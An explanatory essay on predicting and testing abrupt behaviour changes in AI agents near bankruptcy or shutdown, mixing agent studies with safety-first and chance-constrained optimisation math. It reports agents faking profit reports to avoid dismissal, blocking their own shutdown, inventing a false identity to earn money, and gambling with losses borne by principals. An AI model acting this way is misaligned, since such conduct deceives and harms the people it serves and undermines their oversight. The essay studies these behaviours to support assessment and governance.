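# Abrupt changes in the behaviour of AI agents near bankruptcy or shutdown: how to predict, test and govern them

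## What a survival constraint is and what counts as an abrupt change

A survival constraint is a rule that ends an agent's activity when some quantity, usually its money, falls to a set minimum, or when someone dismisses the agent or shuts it down. Firms and animals have always faced such constraints, and AI agents now do too. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own actions over many steps, such as ordering stock and setting prices for a shop. An agent under a survival constraint may behave quite differently when it is close to failure, so someone who has watched it only when failure was remote may know little about what it will do then.

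Economists know the problem from banking. In *The one-in-a-thousand-day problem* (December 2024), Jon Danielsson argues that banks pursue profit on about 999 days in a thousand, but give it up to survive on the remaining day, when a crisis breaks out. He bases the figure on how often crises occur. A typical OECD country has a systemic crisis once in 43 years, and the acute phase is short. One day in a thousand comes to about 16 days over 43 years. The figure is therefore a rough estimate of the share of time a country spends in acute crisis, not a count of the days on which any particular bank changed its behaviour.

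He concludes that a statistical model fitted to the 999 ordinary days cannot predict how likely a crisis is or what banks will do in one. Collecting somewhat more data hardly helps. An observation period of 100 days would have about a 10% chance of including an acute day if such days fell at random, and a chance below 1% if all 16 came in a single block.

Danielsson describes the change as a structural break, but the bank in his account tries throughout to maximise profit and avoid bankruptcy, as in a rule that the economist A. D. Roy published in 1952. On an ordinary day none of the bank's likely actions could ruin it, so its records show little sign of its concern with bankruptcy. This part of the argument also applies to software. Danielsson writes of an instinct to survive as well, but the argument requires only a goal and a floor.

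### A shop, a goal and a floor

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent's written instructions were to generate profits, and they included the line "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". The profit goal and the bankruptcy condition are most of what an assessor needs to identify.

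Profit is the agent's objective, the quantity it should maximise. The money balance is its budget, the resource that ends the agent's activity when it runs out. The horizon is the number of steps over which the agent counts its rewards, so an agent that counts only this week's sales has a short horizon. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each situation, such as what it orders when it has $900 and when it has $30. Nobody writes down a language-model agent's policy in advance, so an observer has to infer it from the agent's behaviour, and can do so only for situations the agent has already met.

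A constraint is binding if it changes the agent's best action. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the budget is user satisfaction rather than money. An AI assistant is trying to please a user, who will end the conversation if accumulated satisfaction runs out. A moderate answer is worth 7 points on average. A very detailed answer is worth only 4.5, because it carries a 5% risk of losing 100 points. The moderate answer is therefore best when the assistant has plenty of points. But if it has 10 points left and one answer to go, it can lose no more than those 10, and the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. The detailed answer is now best, although the assistant's objective is the same and nobody asked it to take risks.

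The budget that determines whether an agent survives can differ from its total wealth. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), agents run simulated online stores for a year, starting with 100,000 yuan. A run ends in bankruptcy after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. Revenue from a sale passes through two other accounts before it reaches the bank. In one example, an order costing 2,447 yuan returns its first cash on day 16. An agent that sells at a profit but doesn't withdraw the proceeds can therefore go bankrupt with no warning sign in its total wealth. Four of the 18 models tested went bankrupt in some of their runs.

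Real businesses run by AI also come close to running out of money. An AI agent has run a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* reported that by May less than $5,000 remained of a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that the café still made no profit in November. On many days its revenue was no more than the cost of running the agent, which the operator pays per token of text processed.

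### Bankruptcy, dismissal and shutdown

An agent can stop operating because it runs out of a resource, because its principal dismisses it for poor results, or because an operator shuts it down for the operator's own reasons. The agent has different ways to keep operating in each case.

Where the resource is money, the agent can spend less, earn more or gamble on a large gain. Which of these is worth trying depends partly on the exact rule for when the agent must stop. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) analyses mathematically an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and must stop as soon as its budget reaches zero or below. Under the ten-day rule in *E-Commerce Bench*, an agent can let its balance go negative and still recover if a late payment arrives in time.

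Dismissal depends on what the principal believes about the agent's results, so the agent has a reason to influence that belief. A false report would not help an agent whose bank account was empty. *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the role of a company's financial manager and told them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. The models both calculated the annual results and reported them to the board, and in some runs they reported a profit that the company had not made.

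An operator may shut down an agent for reasons unrelated to its performance, in which case better work won't prevent the shutdown. The agent can accept the decision, argue against it or obstruct it. *SurvAIval* (November 2026) tested 15 models and measured how often agents protected themselves and how often they did so in a way that blocked the outcome they faced. In scenarios with every source of pressure set high, the blocking rate was 24%.

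### Trained under the constraint, told of it, or unaware of it

A floor can influence an agent's choices only through the agent's training, instructions or observations. An agent trained by trial and error, over many episodes that ended when the money ran out, may have learned a response to low balances that no instruction mentions. Deleting a sentence about bankruptcy from its prompt would not remove that response. By contrast, the operators of the shopkeeper in *Project Vend* told it about the floor in a sentence, and its reaction depended on how a general-purpose model interprets that sentence.

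The agent's belief about the rule can then matter more than the rule itself. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine with $500 and a daily fee of $2, and stopped a run after ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that ten days without sales meant failure. It sent messages about imminent collapse, declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, tried to contact the FBI. The model is now old, but assessors of newer agents also need to consider that an agent can believe it is about to fail while its budget is comfortable. In *E-Commerce Bench*, an agent could make the opposite error and think it has more time than it does. It gets a reminder when its bank balance no longer covers the day's costs, but no tool reports how many of the ten days have passed.

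An agent that doesn't know its budget cannot adjust to it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compared a standard search agent with one that could see how much of its budget remained. The standard agent used the same strategy whether resources were plentiful or scarce, while the informed agent explored broadly when it had plenty and switched to a few precise searches when it had little. With a budget of 10, the informed agent was about as accurate as the standard agent with a budget of 100 (12.8% against 12.6%). A change of policy near the floor can therefore be what the principal wants. An agent that doesn't know its budget will show no such change in any test, but it may still go bankrupt.

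Telling an agent about a danger is also different from telling it to survive. In the simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents were told to fetch treasure, and some gave up the task to avoid a lethal risk, although they had not been told to stay alive. The paper describes this as a survival instinct. A simpler explanation could be that they avoided death because a dead agent cannot fetch treasure, and their caution alone does not show which explanation is right.

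### What "abrupt" can mean

People use the word for three different findings, which need different evidence.

A policy has a true jump when the agent's behaviour in two situations stays different however close the situations become. In the example of the AI assistant with one answer left, the detailed answer is best whenever satisfaction is below 50 points, and the moderate answer is best whenever it is above. Any agent that always takes the best action from a short list will change its behaviour in jumps, if it changes at all. A jump between two nearly identical actions is harmless. The concern is a regime switch, which is a large change of policy caused by a small change in the budget, the time left or the threat.

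Tests alone cannot prove a true jump, because between any two tested balances there are others that nobody tested. Proof requires knowing the rule that produces the behaviour, either by calculating it from a known objective or by reading the program's code. Measurements can then support the proof if the difference in behaviour between two balances stays the same size while the balances are brought closer together.

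The second meaning is a steep but continuous change. Language models usually choose with some randomness, so the probability of an action can climb from 5% to 95% over a narrow range of balances without a jump. To establish this, a tester needs to try several closely spaced balances across the range, with enough runs at each to estimate how often the model takes the action. The type of change can also depend on whether one looks at an individual or a group. In the model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025), each trader flees the market at a fixed threshold of a private signal, but the share of traders who flee changes continuously with the market's condition. This change is steeper when the signals are more precise.

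The third kind of finding, and the most common in experiments on AI agents, is a difference between two test conditions with nothing measured in between. In *SurvAIval*, with the other pressures held high, replacing the threat of permanent deletion with a threat of restriction cut the rate of blocking from 24% to 12%. This is good evidence that the severity of the threat matters, but it is equally compatible with a jump, a steep slope or a steady rise in blocking as the threat becomes more severe.

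Lu and colleagues ran four models five times each through five years of accounts. Every report was correct in the two profitable years, but in the three loss-making years that followed, the models faked 7, 10 and then 14 of each year's 20 reports. The jump from zero is weak evidence of a switch, because an agent has nothing to hide in a profitable year, so the zeros don't show how it would respond to a mild threat. The rise over the loss-making years fits a response that grows with pressure, but there were few runs, and none tested smaller steps, such as a very small loss.

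Speed is separate from all of these. Danielsson is describing speed when he calls the banks' turn to survival almost instantaneous. A policy that varies smoothly with the budget will still produce a sudden change of behaviour if the budget falls suddenly. One order in the most successful *Vending-Bench* run came to $117. An agent whose policy shifted gradually between balances of $150 and $50 could cross that whole range with one such purchase, and to an owner checking the accounts the next morning, the change would appear abrupt. For monitoring, the width of that range relative to the budget's usual movements therefore matters more than whether the policy is mathematically continuous.

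### What an assessor has to find out

Assessing an agent means finding out how close to bankruptcy or shutdown it must be before its behaviour changes, in which direction, how often it will be that close, and who bears the loss.

The point at which behaviour changes is easiest to locate for money, since a tester can set the balance to any figure. Dismissal and shutdown have no ready-made scale. There is no obvious midpoint between restriction and deletion, so a tester who wants intermediate points has to construct them, for example by varying the stated probability of shutdown or the time until it happens.

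We also cannot assume which way an agent's behaviour will change near the floor. It may hoard, giving up reward to raise its chance of survival, as Danielsson's banks do. It may also gamble for survival, taking a risky or worse-than-average action because that action offers a way out and its worst losses fall on others. A smaller budget does not necessarily make an agent less honest. In *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Chopra told agents in a simulated internet that they would "die" if they ran out of tokens, and gave one agent 10,000 tokens and another a million. The poorer agent kept to lawful methods and earned nothing, while the richer one invented a name, an address and an education to get work. These were single runs at two very different budgets, and both agents suspected a simulation, so the results don't establish a general pattern. They are still a reason not to assume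 that the most desperate agent will behave worst.

How often the agent is in the stress regime, the conditions in which the survival constraint binds or is about to bind, depends on the business as well as the model. The one-in-a-thousand figure is for countries in banking crises and doesn't apply to a café whose daily costs match its takings. An agent running that café may be in the stress regime during an ordinary week.

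An agent may not bear all of the loss it causes. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say an agent has limited liability when it can lose at most its remaining budget. In their example, the assistant with 10 points left counts the worst outcome of its detailed answer as a loss of 10, although the full loss is 100. If the principal is liable for the excess, it bears the other 90.

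## Writing down the objective and the survival constraint

The profit goal and the $0 floor in *Project Vend* do not specify how large a chance of bankruptcy the shopkeeper may accept, over what period, or what it should do if every available action carries a larger chance than that. If the designer does not decide these things, the agent's training or its reading of the prompt will determine them.

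Economists and mathematicians have written "make money, but survive" as a formula in several ways since the 1950s. The formulas look alike, but when an agent is nearly out of money, the best action under one can be the opposite of the best action under another.

### The main forms

Let W be the agent's wealth at the end of some period and L the floor. Roy's safety-first rule of 1952 picks the action with the lowest shortfall probability:

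minimise P(W < L)

Roy assumed that an investor knows only the mean of final wealth, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely outcomes spread around the mean. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) explains that Roy relied on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution. If μ is above the floor L, the shortfall probability is at most σ²/(μ − L)². That bound is lowest when (μ − L)/σ is highest, so the investor should choose the action whose average outcome lies the most standard deviations above the floor. William Sharpe described the same ratio in 1966, and investors now call it the Sharpe ratio. Roy doubted that people seeking advice would be grateful to be told to maximise expected utility, the standard alternative. A floor is much easier to specify than a utility function, which still makes Roy's approach attractive to someone who has to instruct an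 agent.

Profit matters in Roy's rule only as a means to safety. Once an agent can reach the floor with certainty, it has no reason to earn more. The phrase "maximise profit subject to not going bankrupt", which people often credit to Roy, is therefore closer to the rule that Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, proposed:

maximise E[W] subject to P(W < L) ≤ α

Here E[W] is average final wealth and α is the highest shortfall probability the principal will accept. *Portfolio Optimization* (Engels, 2004), a thesis written at the Dutch bank Rabobank, uses this form because the bank already had values for α and the minimum wealth level. Its AAA credit rating implied a default probability below 0.01% a year, and default meant having no capital left. The thesis also describes Kataoka's rule, which fixes α and maximises L, the level that wealth will stay above with probability 1 − α.

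Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, put this kind of constraint into a general form for planning under uncertainty. In modern notation it is:

maximise E[f(a, ξ)] subject to P(g(a, ξ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α

The agent chooses a, while ξ is whatever it cannot control, such as prices or demand. The function f is the reward and g is the margin above the floor. If f is final wealth and g is final wealth minus L, this is Telser's rule again, but g could also be the margin on stock or user satisfaction. An agent can have several such constraints. If a shop agent has a 5% limit on bankruptcy and another 5% limit on dismissal, its chance of at least one of them can be as high as 10%.

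The constraint also needs a stated period, because a limit of 5% a month allows a 46% chance of failure over a year if the months are independent. The formulas above use only wealth at the end of the period, whereas an operator usually stops an agent the first time its balance crosses the floor. A balance that moves up and down in many small steps, with no trend, is about twice as likely to touch a given floor at some point as to finish below it. Bayraktar and Young (2012), in *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint on the Probability*, limit the probability that an investor's wealth reaches zero during the investor's lifetime, which is closer to a constraint on crossing the floor at any time.

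### From a probability to a margin of safety

If final wealth follows a normal distribution, a limit on its shortfall probability becomes a simple inequality. The shortfall probability is then Φ((L − μ)/σ), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. Let z be the number for which Φ(−z) = α. Because Φ always increases, the shortfall probability is at most α exactly when (L − μ)/σ ≤ −z. Multiplying by σ and rearranging gives:

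μ − zσ ≥ L

The mean must exceed the floor by at least z standard deviations. For a 5% limit, z is 1.645, which NYU Stern's lecture slides *Objective Functions* (2002) round to 1.65. For Rabobank's 0.01% limit, z is about 3.72. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) discusses such conversions for a wider class of problems. The converted constraint contains no random quantity, so software can check it before the agent acts.

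### A worked example

An agent divides its wealth w between cash, which returns 2%, and a risky asset whose return has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%. It cannot borrow. The probability that it ends the period with less than 90 must be at most 5%.

If the agent puts a share x of its wealth into the risky asset, its final wealth has mean w(1.02 + 0.08x) and standard deviation 0.20xw. Putting these into the inequality, with z = 1.645, gives:

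w(1.02 + 0.08x − 0.329x) ≥ 90

x ≤ (1.02 − 90/w) / 0.249

The risky asset has the higher mean, so an agent following Telser's rule holds as much of it as the constraint allows. The risky share is 48% at wealth 100, 29% at 95 and 8% at 90. It reaches zero at 88.24, the wealth from which cash alone grows to exactly 90. Above about 117, the constraint no longer binds and the agent puts everything into the risky asset.

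As wealth falls from 117 to 88.24, each unit lost lowers the risky share by 3 to 5 percentage points, with no regime switch. A tester who tried closely spaced balances in this range would see the agent grow steadily more cautious.

The permitted share depends heavily on the assumption of normality. If the designer trusts only the mean and standard deviation and uses Chebyshev's inequality, the required margin rises from 1.645 to 4.47 standard deviations, and the permitted share at wealth 100 falls from 48% to 15%. Setting α to zero would force the agent to hold only cash however rich it was, because a normal distribution gives losses of any size some probability.

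### When no action meets the limit

Below 88.24, cash is certain to end short of the floor, and every holding of the risky asset has a shortfall probability far above 5%. The problem is then infeasible, meaning that no portfolio meets the limit, and Telser's rule does not cover this case. The agent will still do something, so it needs a fallback rule for choosing an action when it cannot satisfy the constraint.

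An obvious fallback is to minimise the shortfall probability, which is Roy's rule. Suppose wealth is 88. Cash grows to 89.76 and is certain to miss the floor, by 0.24. With everything in the risky asset, final wealth has a mean of 96.8 and a standard deviation of 17.6, so the shortfall probability is Φ(−0.386), or about 35%. Smaller risky holdings have a higher shortfall probability, about 40% for a 10% share. The agent therefore puts 100% into the risky asset, although it held none at wealth 88.24, so its allocation changes discontinuously.

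Other fallbacks give quite different results at the same wealth. If the agent follows Kataoka's rule and maximises the level it will stay above with 95% probability, it holds only cash. It could instead minimise the average gap, which is the average amount by which it ends below 90, counting outcomes above 90 as zero.

| Fallback rule at wealth 88 | Risky share | Chance of ending below 90 | Average gap |
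|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the shortfall probability | 100% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Kataoka's rule | 0% | 100% | 0.24 |
| Minimise the average gap | 1.2% | 77% | 0.18 |

The objective, the constraint, the market and the agent's wealth are the same in every row, so the jump comes from the fallback rule. Under Kataoka's rule there is no jump. An agent that minimises the average gap takes more risk as it gets poorer, but gradually, and at wealth 80 its risky share is about 47%. A designer could also have the agent stop and ask its principal. Dropping the constraint would bring the jump back, because an agent that only maximises its expected return puts 100% of its wealth in the risky asset.

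Designers often don't state what an agent should do when it cannot meet the survival constraint, and the theory hasn't encouraged them to. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, assume that a solution exists and note that there is none if the floor is set too high. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, observes that an investor who starts below the survival level will seek risk, but adds that this case does not apply to the typical investor. It does apply to an agent that has been losing money. The constraint can also be impossible to meet for an agent that isn't extremely poor. In one of Arzac's examples, every mixture of two assets has at least a 35% chance of ruin, so no limit below 35% can be met.

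Roy's own rule had a safeguard that later users often dropped. Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) point out in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* that he also required expected final wealth to be no lower than the disaster level. For an investor who trades continuously, they find that without this condition the problem either becomes trivial or leads the investor to borrow heavily in pursuit of a target. The one-period example shows both patterns. Above 88.24, Roy's rule trivially recommends cash, and below it the agent puts everything into the risky asset to try to reach the floor. If the agent could borrow, it would buy even more of the risky asset, because each increase in that holding slightly lowers the shortfall probability, from 35.0% towards a limit of 34.5%. Restoring Roy's condition would not remove the jump at 88.24, where the risky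 asset's mean outcome is about 97. The condition would matter only below 81.82, where even the risky asset ends below the floor of 90 on average.

An agent that minimises the shortfall probability may also prefer assets with negative skew, which produce frequent small gains and an occasional large loss. Pav's approximation implies that negative skew makes a shortfall less likely if the mean outcome is less than one standard deviation above the floor. At wealth 88, the risky asset's mean is only 0.39 standard deviations above the floor. Among assets with that same mean and standard deviation, the agent would tend to pick the one with the rare large loss.

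### Limiting the size of a loss

A chance constraint limits how often the agent falls below the floor, but not how far. Suppose an agent with wealth 100 can take a bet that has a 96% chance of leaving it with 110 and a 4% chance of leaving it with 20. The 4% shortfall probability is within the 5% limit. The bet's mean outcome is 106.4, compared with 105.9 from holding 48% of the risky asset, so an agent following Telser's rule would choose the bet. The bet would still meet the limit if the bad outcome were 0 instead of 20.

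Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. For the bet, the worst 5% of cases are the four that end at 20 and one that ends at 110, which average 38. A rule that this average must be at least 90 excludes the bet.

The two kinds of limit hardly differ when outcomes are normally distributed. The formula in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy* (2014) puts the average of the worst 5% of outcomes at μ − 2.06σ. Requiring this average to be at least 90 permits a risky share of 36% at wealth 100 and 6% at wealth 90, the same shares that a chance constraint of about 2% would permit. Both limits become infeasible at a wealth of 88.24. But if the agent then maximises the tail average instead, it will hold cash, so its policy doesn't jump.

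The choice of limit matters more when an agent can shape its own distribution of outcomes. Basak and Shapiro analyse an investor who can buy protection against any state of the market and must finish at or above a floor with a stated probability, say 99%. Protection costs most in the worst states, so the cheapest way to comply is to leave the worst 1% of states unprotected and meet the floor in the rest. The investor pays for the protection by accepting less wealth elsewhere, including in the unprotected states, where losses are therefore larger than they would be without a limit.

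Basak and Shapiro also find that, before the deadline, the limit makes the investor more cautious or has little effect while the market is good. As conditions worsen towards the unprotected states, the investor takes more risk than someone without a limit, still hoping to reach the floor. If they worsen further, the investor gives up on the floor and returns to an ordinary level of risk. These changes in risk are continuous before the deadline, but they occur over a narrower range of market conditions as it approaches. Final wealth does jump, because the investor finishes either at the floor or well below it.

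Their alternative is to limit the expected size of the shortfall, valued at market prices. This measure differs from the related conditional value at risk because it counts losses below a fixed floor rather than averaging over a fixed share of cases. Under this limit, the investor keeps some protection even in the worst states and never takes more risk than an investor without a limit.

In the settings Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger under the chance constraint than with no limit at all. Compared with losses under the limit on expected losses, they ranged from about equal to sixteen times as large, with the biggest ratios where that limit was tightest. So the chance constraint's main fault in these calculations is that it gives hardly any protection in the worst states, rather than the small extra losses it causes there. Zhang, Zhou and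 Zhou find that adding sudden price jumps to the model moves the investor towards full protection and eases the problem.

If the agent has limited liability, a limit on losses must also count the losses its principal bears, because an average of the agent's recorded balances leaves them out.

### Penalties and constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, such as 1 for every episode that ends in bankruptcy, and a limit d on the average cost. A common method turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises:

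average reward − λ × (average cost − d)

The penalty weight λ is called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. The weight rises when the average cost is above d and falls when it is below d, but never goes below zero.

Bayraktar and Young solve their lifetime problem this way, with a penalty that the investor incurs at ruin. A harsher penalty lowers the probability of ruin, so they can search for the penalty that brings that probability exactly to the limit. With a penalty of zero, the investor behaves as if there were no limit.

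The same thing happens in training if the constraint is slack, meaning that the average cost stays below the limit without any penalty. The weight settles at zero, and the agent learns nothing from the constraint. It may still learn to avoid bankruptcy because of its continuation value, the reward it expects from later steps if it survives. But if almost no episode in the training simulation comes near the floor, the agent can satisfy the constraint throughout training without ever having to respond to it.

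An agent can also meet the limit on average while failing often in the stress regime. Suppose 5% of episodes start close to the floor. An agent that goes bankrupt in 80% of those and in 1% of the others has an overall rate of 4.95%, which is within a 5% limit. Applying the limit separately to each starting point would prevent this, but from some starting points, such as wealth 88 in the worked example, no policy can meet it.

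If training took place only at such a starting point, the average cost would never fall to d, and λ would keep rising. Reward would count for less and less until the agent was in effect minimising cost alone. The agent would then be following a fallback rule that nobody wrote down. If each failure to reach the floor has a cost of 1, that rule is to minimise the probability of a shortfall, and the agent puts everything in the risky asset. If the cost is instead the size of the shortfall, the agent puts about 1% in the risky asset.

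A designer could replace the limit with a fixed penalty, K, for ending below the floor, so that the agent maximises E[W] − K × P(W < L). Arzac notes that a fixed cap on the shortfall probability conflicts with the axioms of expected utility, because no gain, however large, can compensate for even a tiny increase above the cap. Someone who accepts those axioms and cares only about average wealth and the probability of ruin has to use a fixed penalty.

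But the fixed penalty can create a jump that the cap does not. With K = 30 in the worked example, the agent puts 100% into the risky asset at any wealth above about 95.7. Just below that, it holds only 21%. As wealth falls further, the share shrinks to zero at 88.24, then jumps back to 100% below that. An assessor who tested this agent only at wealth 100 and 88 would find 100% in the risky asset both times and might conclude that the constraint had no effect.

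A designer also cannot always find a penalty that reproduces a given cap on shortfall probability. At wealth 100, an agent with a penalty just under 37 puts all its wealth in the risky asset and has a 16% shortfall probability. With a penalty just over 37, it puts in 36% and has a 2% shortfall probability. No penalty makes it choose 48%, which would give exactly 5%. This is a counterexample to Arzac's argument that such a gap cannot occur when outcomes are normal and their means lie above the floor. Training that kept adjusting the penalty could still reach 5% on average by alternating between the two policies, but the agent would then put all its wealth in the risky asset in about 22% of episodes.

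The table below gives the risky share in the worked example when the agent's wealth is above the floor, at the floor, and at 88, where holding cash can no longer bring it up to the floor. Limits are at 5%.

| Form of the rule | Wealth 100 | Wealth 90 | Wealth 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, or a multiplier of zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Roy: minimise the shortfall probability | 0% | 0% | 100% |
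| Kataoka: maximise the level held with 95% probability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance constraint (Telser; Charnes and Cooper) | 48% | 8% | No permitted action; the fallback rule decides |
| Limit on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes | 36% | 6% | No permitted action; 0% if the agent then maximises that average |
| Fixed penalty of 30 for ending below the floor | 100% | 4% | 100% |

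## Calculating where the best action changes

A safety-first rule evaluates a single decision by the wealth it leads to. An agent that runs a business makes many decisions, and if it goes bankrupt at any of them, it also loses its continuation value. An assessor who can list the agent's actions, their possible results and the number of steps that count can calculate the best action at every balance and see where it changes.

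Jarne Ornia and colleagues presented a model for this at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They adapted it from *The Survival Bandit Problem*, in which the agent has to learn the odds while it plays. In their model the agent already knows the odds, which makes an exact calculation possible.

### The clipped reward and the value of continuing

Let b be the budget before a step and R the reward from the chosen action, which is negative for a loss. The new budget is:

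b′ = b + max(−b, R)

A loss larger than the budget reduces it only to zero, where the agent stops permanently. The only reward the agent receives is the clipped reward, max(−b, R), where b is the current budget and R is the reward before clipping. Over a whole run, the clipped rewards add up to the final budget minus the starting budget. An agent that maximises their average total therefore maximises its average final budget, with bankruptcy counted as zero and no separate term for risk or survival.

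With k rounds left, the value of an action is:

average clipped reward now + average continuation value with k − 1 rounds left

Clipping limits a risky action's losses but not its gains, so at low budgets the first term favours risky actions. The second term favours safer ones, because an agent that goes bankrupt has a continuation value of zero. Which term matters more depends on the budget and the number of rounds left.

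Backward induction finds the best action in each round, starting with the last, where there is no continuation value. The values calculated for each round become the continuation values for the round before. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of rounds, so an ordinary computer can handle long horizons when there is a single budget and a short list of actions.

### A coin game

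Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the model with two coins. Silver always pays 1. Gold wins or loses 10 with equal chance, so it averages zero. Without the floor, an agent that wanted the highest average would always flip silver.

In the last round, silver raises a budget of b to b + 1. If b is 10 or less, gold leads to b + 10 half the time and to zero otherwise, an average of b/2 + 5. The two options are equal when b is 8, so gold is better below 8 and silver is better above it.

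Now suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and three rounds to play. If it flips gold and wins, it has 11 with two rounds left, and its best move is to flip gold again. If it wins again, it has 21, and playing silver in the last round brings it to 22. If it loses, it has 1, and flipping gold in the last round is worth 5.5 on average. The second gold flip is therefore worth 13.75, the average of 22 and 5.5, compared with 13 for playing silver twice. Since losing the first flip leaves the agent with nothing, opening with gold is worth half of 13.75, or 6.875. Opening with silver leaves the agent with 2 and two rounds to play, which is worth 6.5, so gold is the better opening move.

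The advantage of 0.375 comes entirely from the second gamble. If the agent played safely after winning its first flip, it would have 13 half the time, so gold first would also be worth 6.5.

With ten rounds, choosing silver first is worth 11 and choosing gold first is worth 10. An agent that keeps choosing silver reaches a budget of 10 before the last round, which is above the threshold at which gambling becomes worthwhile.

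The table shows the best action at every whole-number budget. The last column shows how much more gold is worth than silver at a budget of 1.

| Rounds left | Gold better | Equal | Silver better | Gold minus silver at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–7 | 8 | 9 and above | 3.5 |
| 2 | 11–13 | 1–7, 14 | 8–10, 15 and above | 0 |
| 3 | 1–3 | 4–6, 11–13 | 7–10, 14 and above | 0.375 |
| 4 | 11–12 | 1–5 | 6–10, 13 and above | 0 |
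| 5 | 1–2 | 3–4, 11 | 5–10, 12 and above | 0.09 |
| 6 | none | 1–3 | 4 and above | 0 |
| 7 | none | 1–2 | 3 and above | 0 |
| 8 | none | 1 | 2 and above | 0 |
| 9 or more | none | none | all | −0.5 or lower |

For budgets up to 10, silver is strictly better whenever the budget and the number of rounds left add up to more than 9, because the agent can then reach the last round with a budget above 8 without taking risks.

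With two rounds left, the best action is silver at a budget of 10, gold at 12 and silver again at 15. An agent with 12 can lose once and still play the last round, but with a budget of only 2, where limited liability makes gold attractive again. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a smaller budget never lowers the expected reward in the last round, because the agent has less to lose. An agent with 1 can expect to gain 4.5 in that round, compared with only 1 for an agent with 20.

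An assessor therefore cannot assume that a single threshold separates risky behaviour from safe behaviour. This is also true when the goal is simply to avoid ruin. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (Guilmant, Luca and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who plays forever with only that goal. It shows that the best action can keep changing as the investor gets richer, without ever settling into a repeating pattern, even with just two actions and no gain or loss larger than 3. These changes matter little in practice, because the risk of ruin is tiny at high fortunes and a strategy that sticks to one well-chosen action above some level can come arbitrarily close to the minimum risk. It is useful to calculate both which action is best and by how much, since a change between two nearly equal actions may make almost no difference.

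### What the principal loses

When the agent flips gold with a budget of 1 and loses, its balance falls by 1. Someone has to pay the other 9. If that is the principal, the three-round game has these results under the agent's best policy:

| Sequence | Probability | Agent's gain | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold loses | 50% | −1 | −10 |
| Gold wins twice, then silver | 25% | 21 | 21 |
| Gold wins, loses, wins | 12.5% | 10 | 10 |
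| Gold wins, loses, loses | 12.5% | −1 | −10 |
| Average | | 5.875 | 0.25 |

The agent goes bankrupt in 62.5% of games. The principal gains 0.25 on average, but would have gained 3 for certain if the agent had played silver throughout. The two averages in the last row differ by 5.625, which is the debt of 9 multiplied by the 62.5% chance of incurring it.

Ties in the first table can matter to the principal too. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and two rounds left. Whether it plays silver then gold or gold then silver, it ends with 12 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it has no reason to prefer either order. The principal gains 1 on average if gold comes last but only 0.5 if gold comes first, because a failed gold flip in the first round also loses the silver payment. A rational agent may choose either order, but an assessor who solves the game with software will see only one, depending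 on how the program breaks ties.

In the three-round game, an agent that opens with silver still does best to flip gold later, and it then goes bankrupt half the time. A test that records only the opening move would miss the later flip and could wrongly suggest that the agent has decided to play safely.

### General results about budgets and horizons

Backward induction solves one game at a time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove general results, each of which gives a condition that guarantees the agent will choose a certain kind of action. The agent may still choose that action if the condition fails.

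For any number of rounds, there is a budget above which the agent always takes the action with the highest average reward. Such a budget covers every loss that could occur, so clipping never applies and survival is certain. The proof uses a budget equal to the number of rounds left times the largest possible reward or loss. This can be far more than needed. With five rounds left in the coin game, it comes to 50, although silver is already strictly better from 12 upwards.

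The main result on risk aversion concerns the action with the best chance of surviving the next step. Let β be the smallest amount by which its survival probability exceeds that of any other action at low budgets. Let ε be the most clipped reward the agent could give up now by choosing it. (The paper's printed definition of ε has the opposite sign to the one its proof requires.) Finally, let v_max and v_min be the highest and lowest continuation values at any budget above zero. The agent chooses the safest action if:

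β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max

With ten rounds in the coin game, silver has a survival advantage of 0.5 at budgets up to 10. Gold's clipped average is at most 4.5, so choosing silver gives up at most 3.5. The nine rounds left after the first are worth 9 for most budgets and reach a maximum of 9.75 at a budget of 4. From there, seven flips of silver take the agent to 11 with two rounds left, where gold is worth 0.75 more than silver. The right-hand side is therefore (3.5 + 0.75)/9.75, or about 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the agent must choose silver. With nine rounds the right-hand side is 0.49 and the condition still holds. With eight rounds it is 0.55 and the condition fails. Eight rounds is also where silver stops being strictly better at a budget of 1. In less tidy games, the condition will usually be stricter than necessary.

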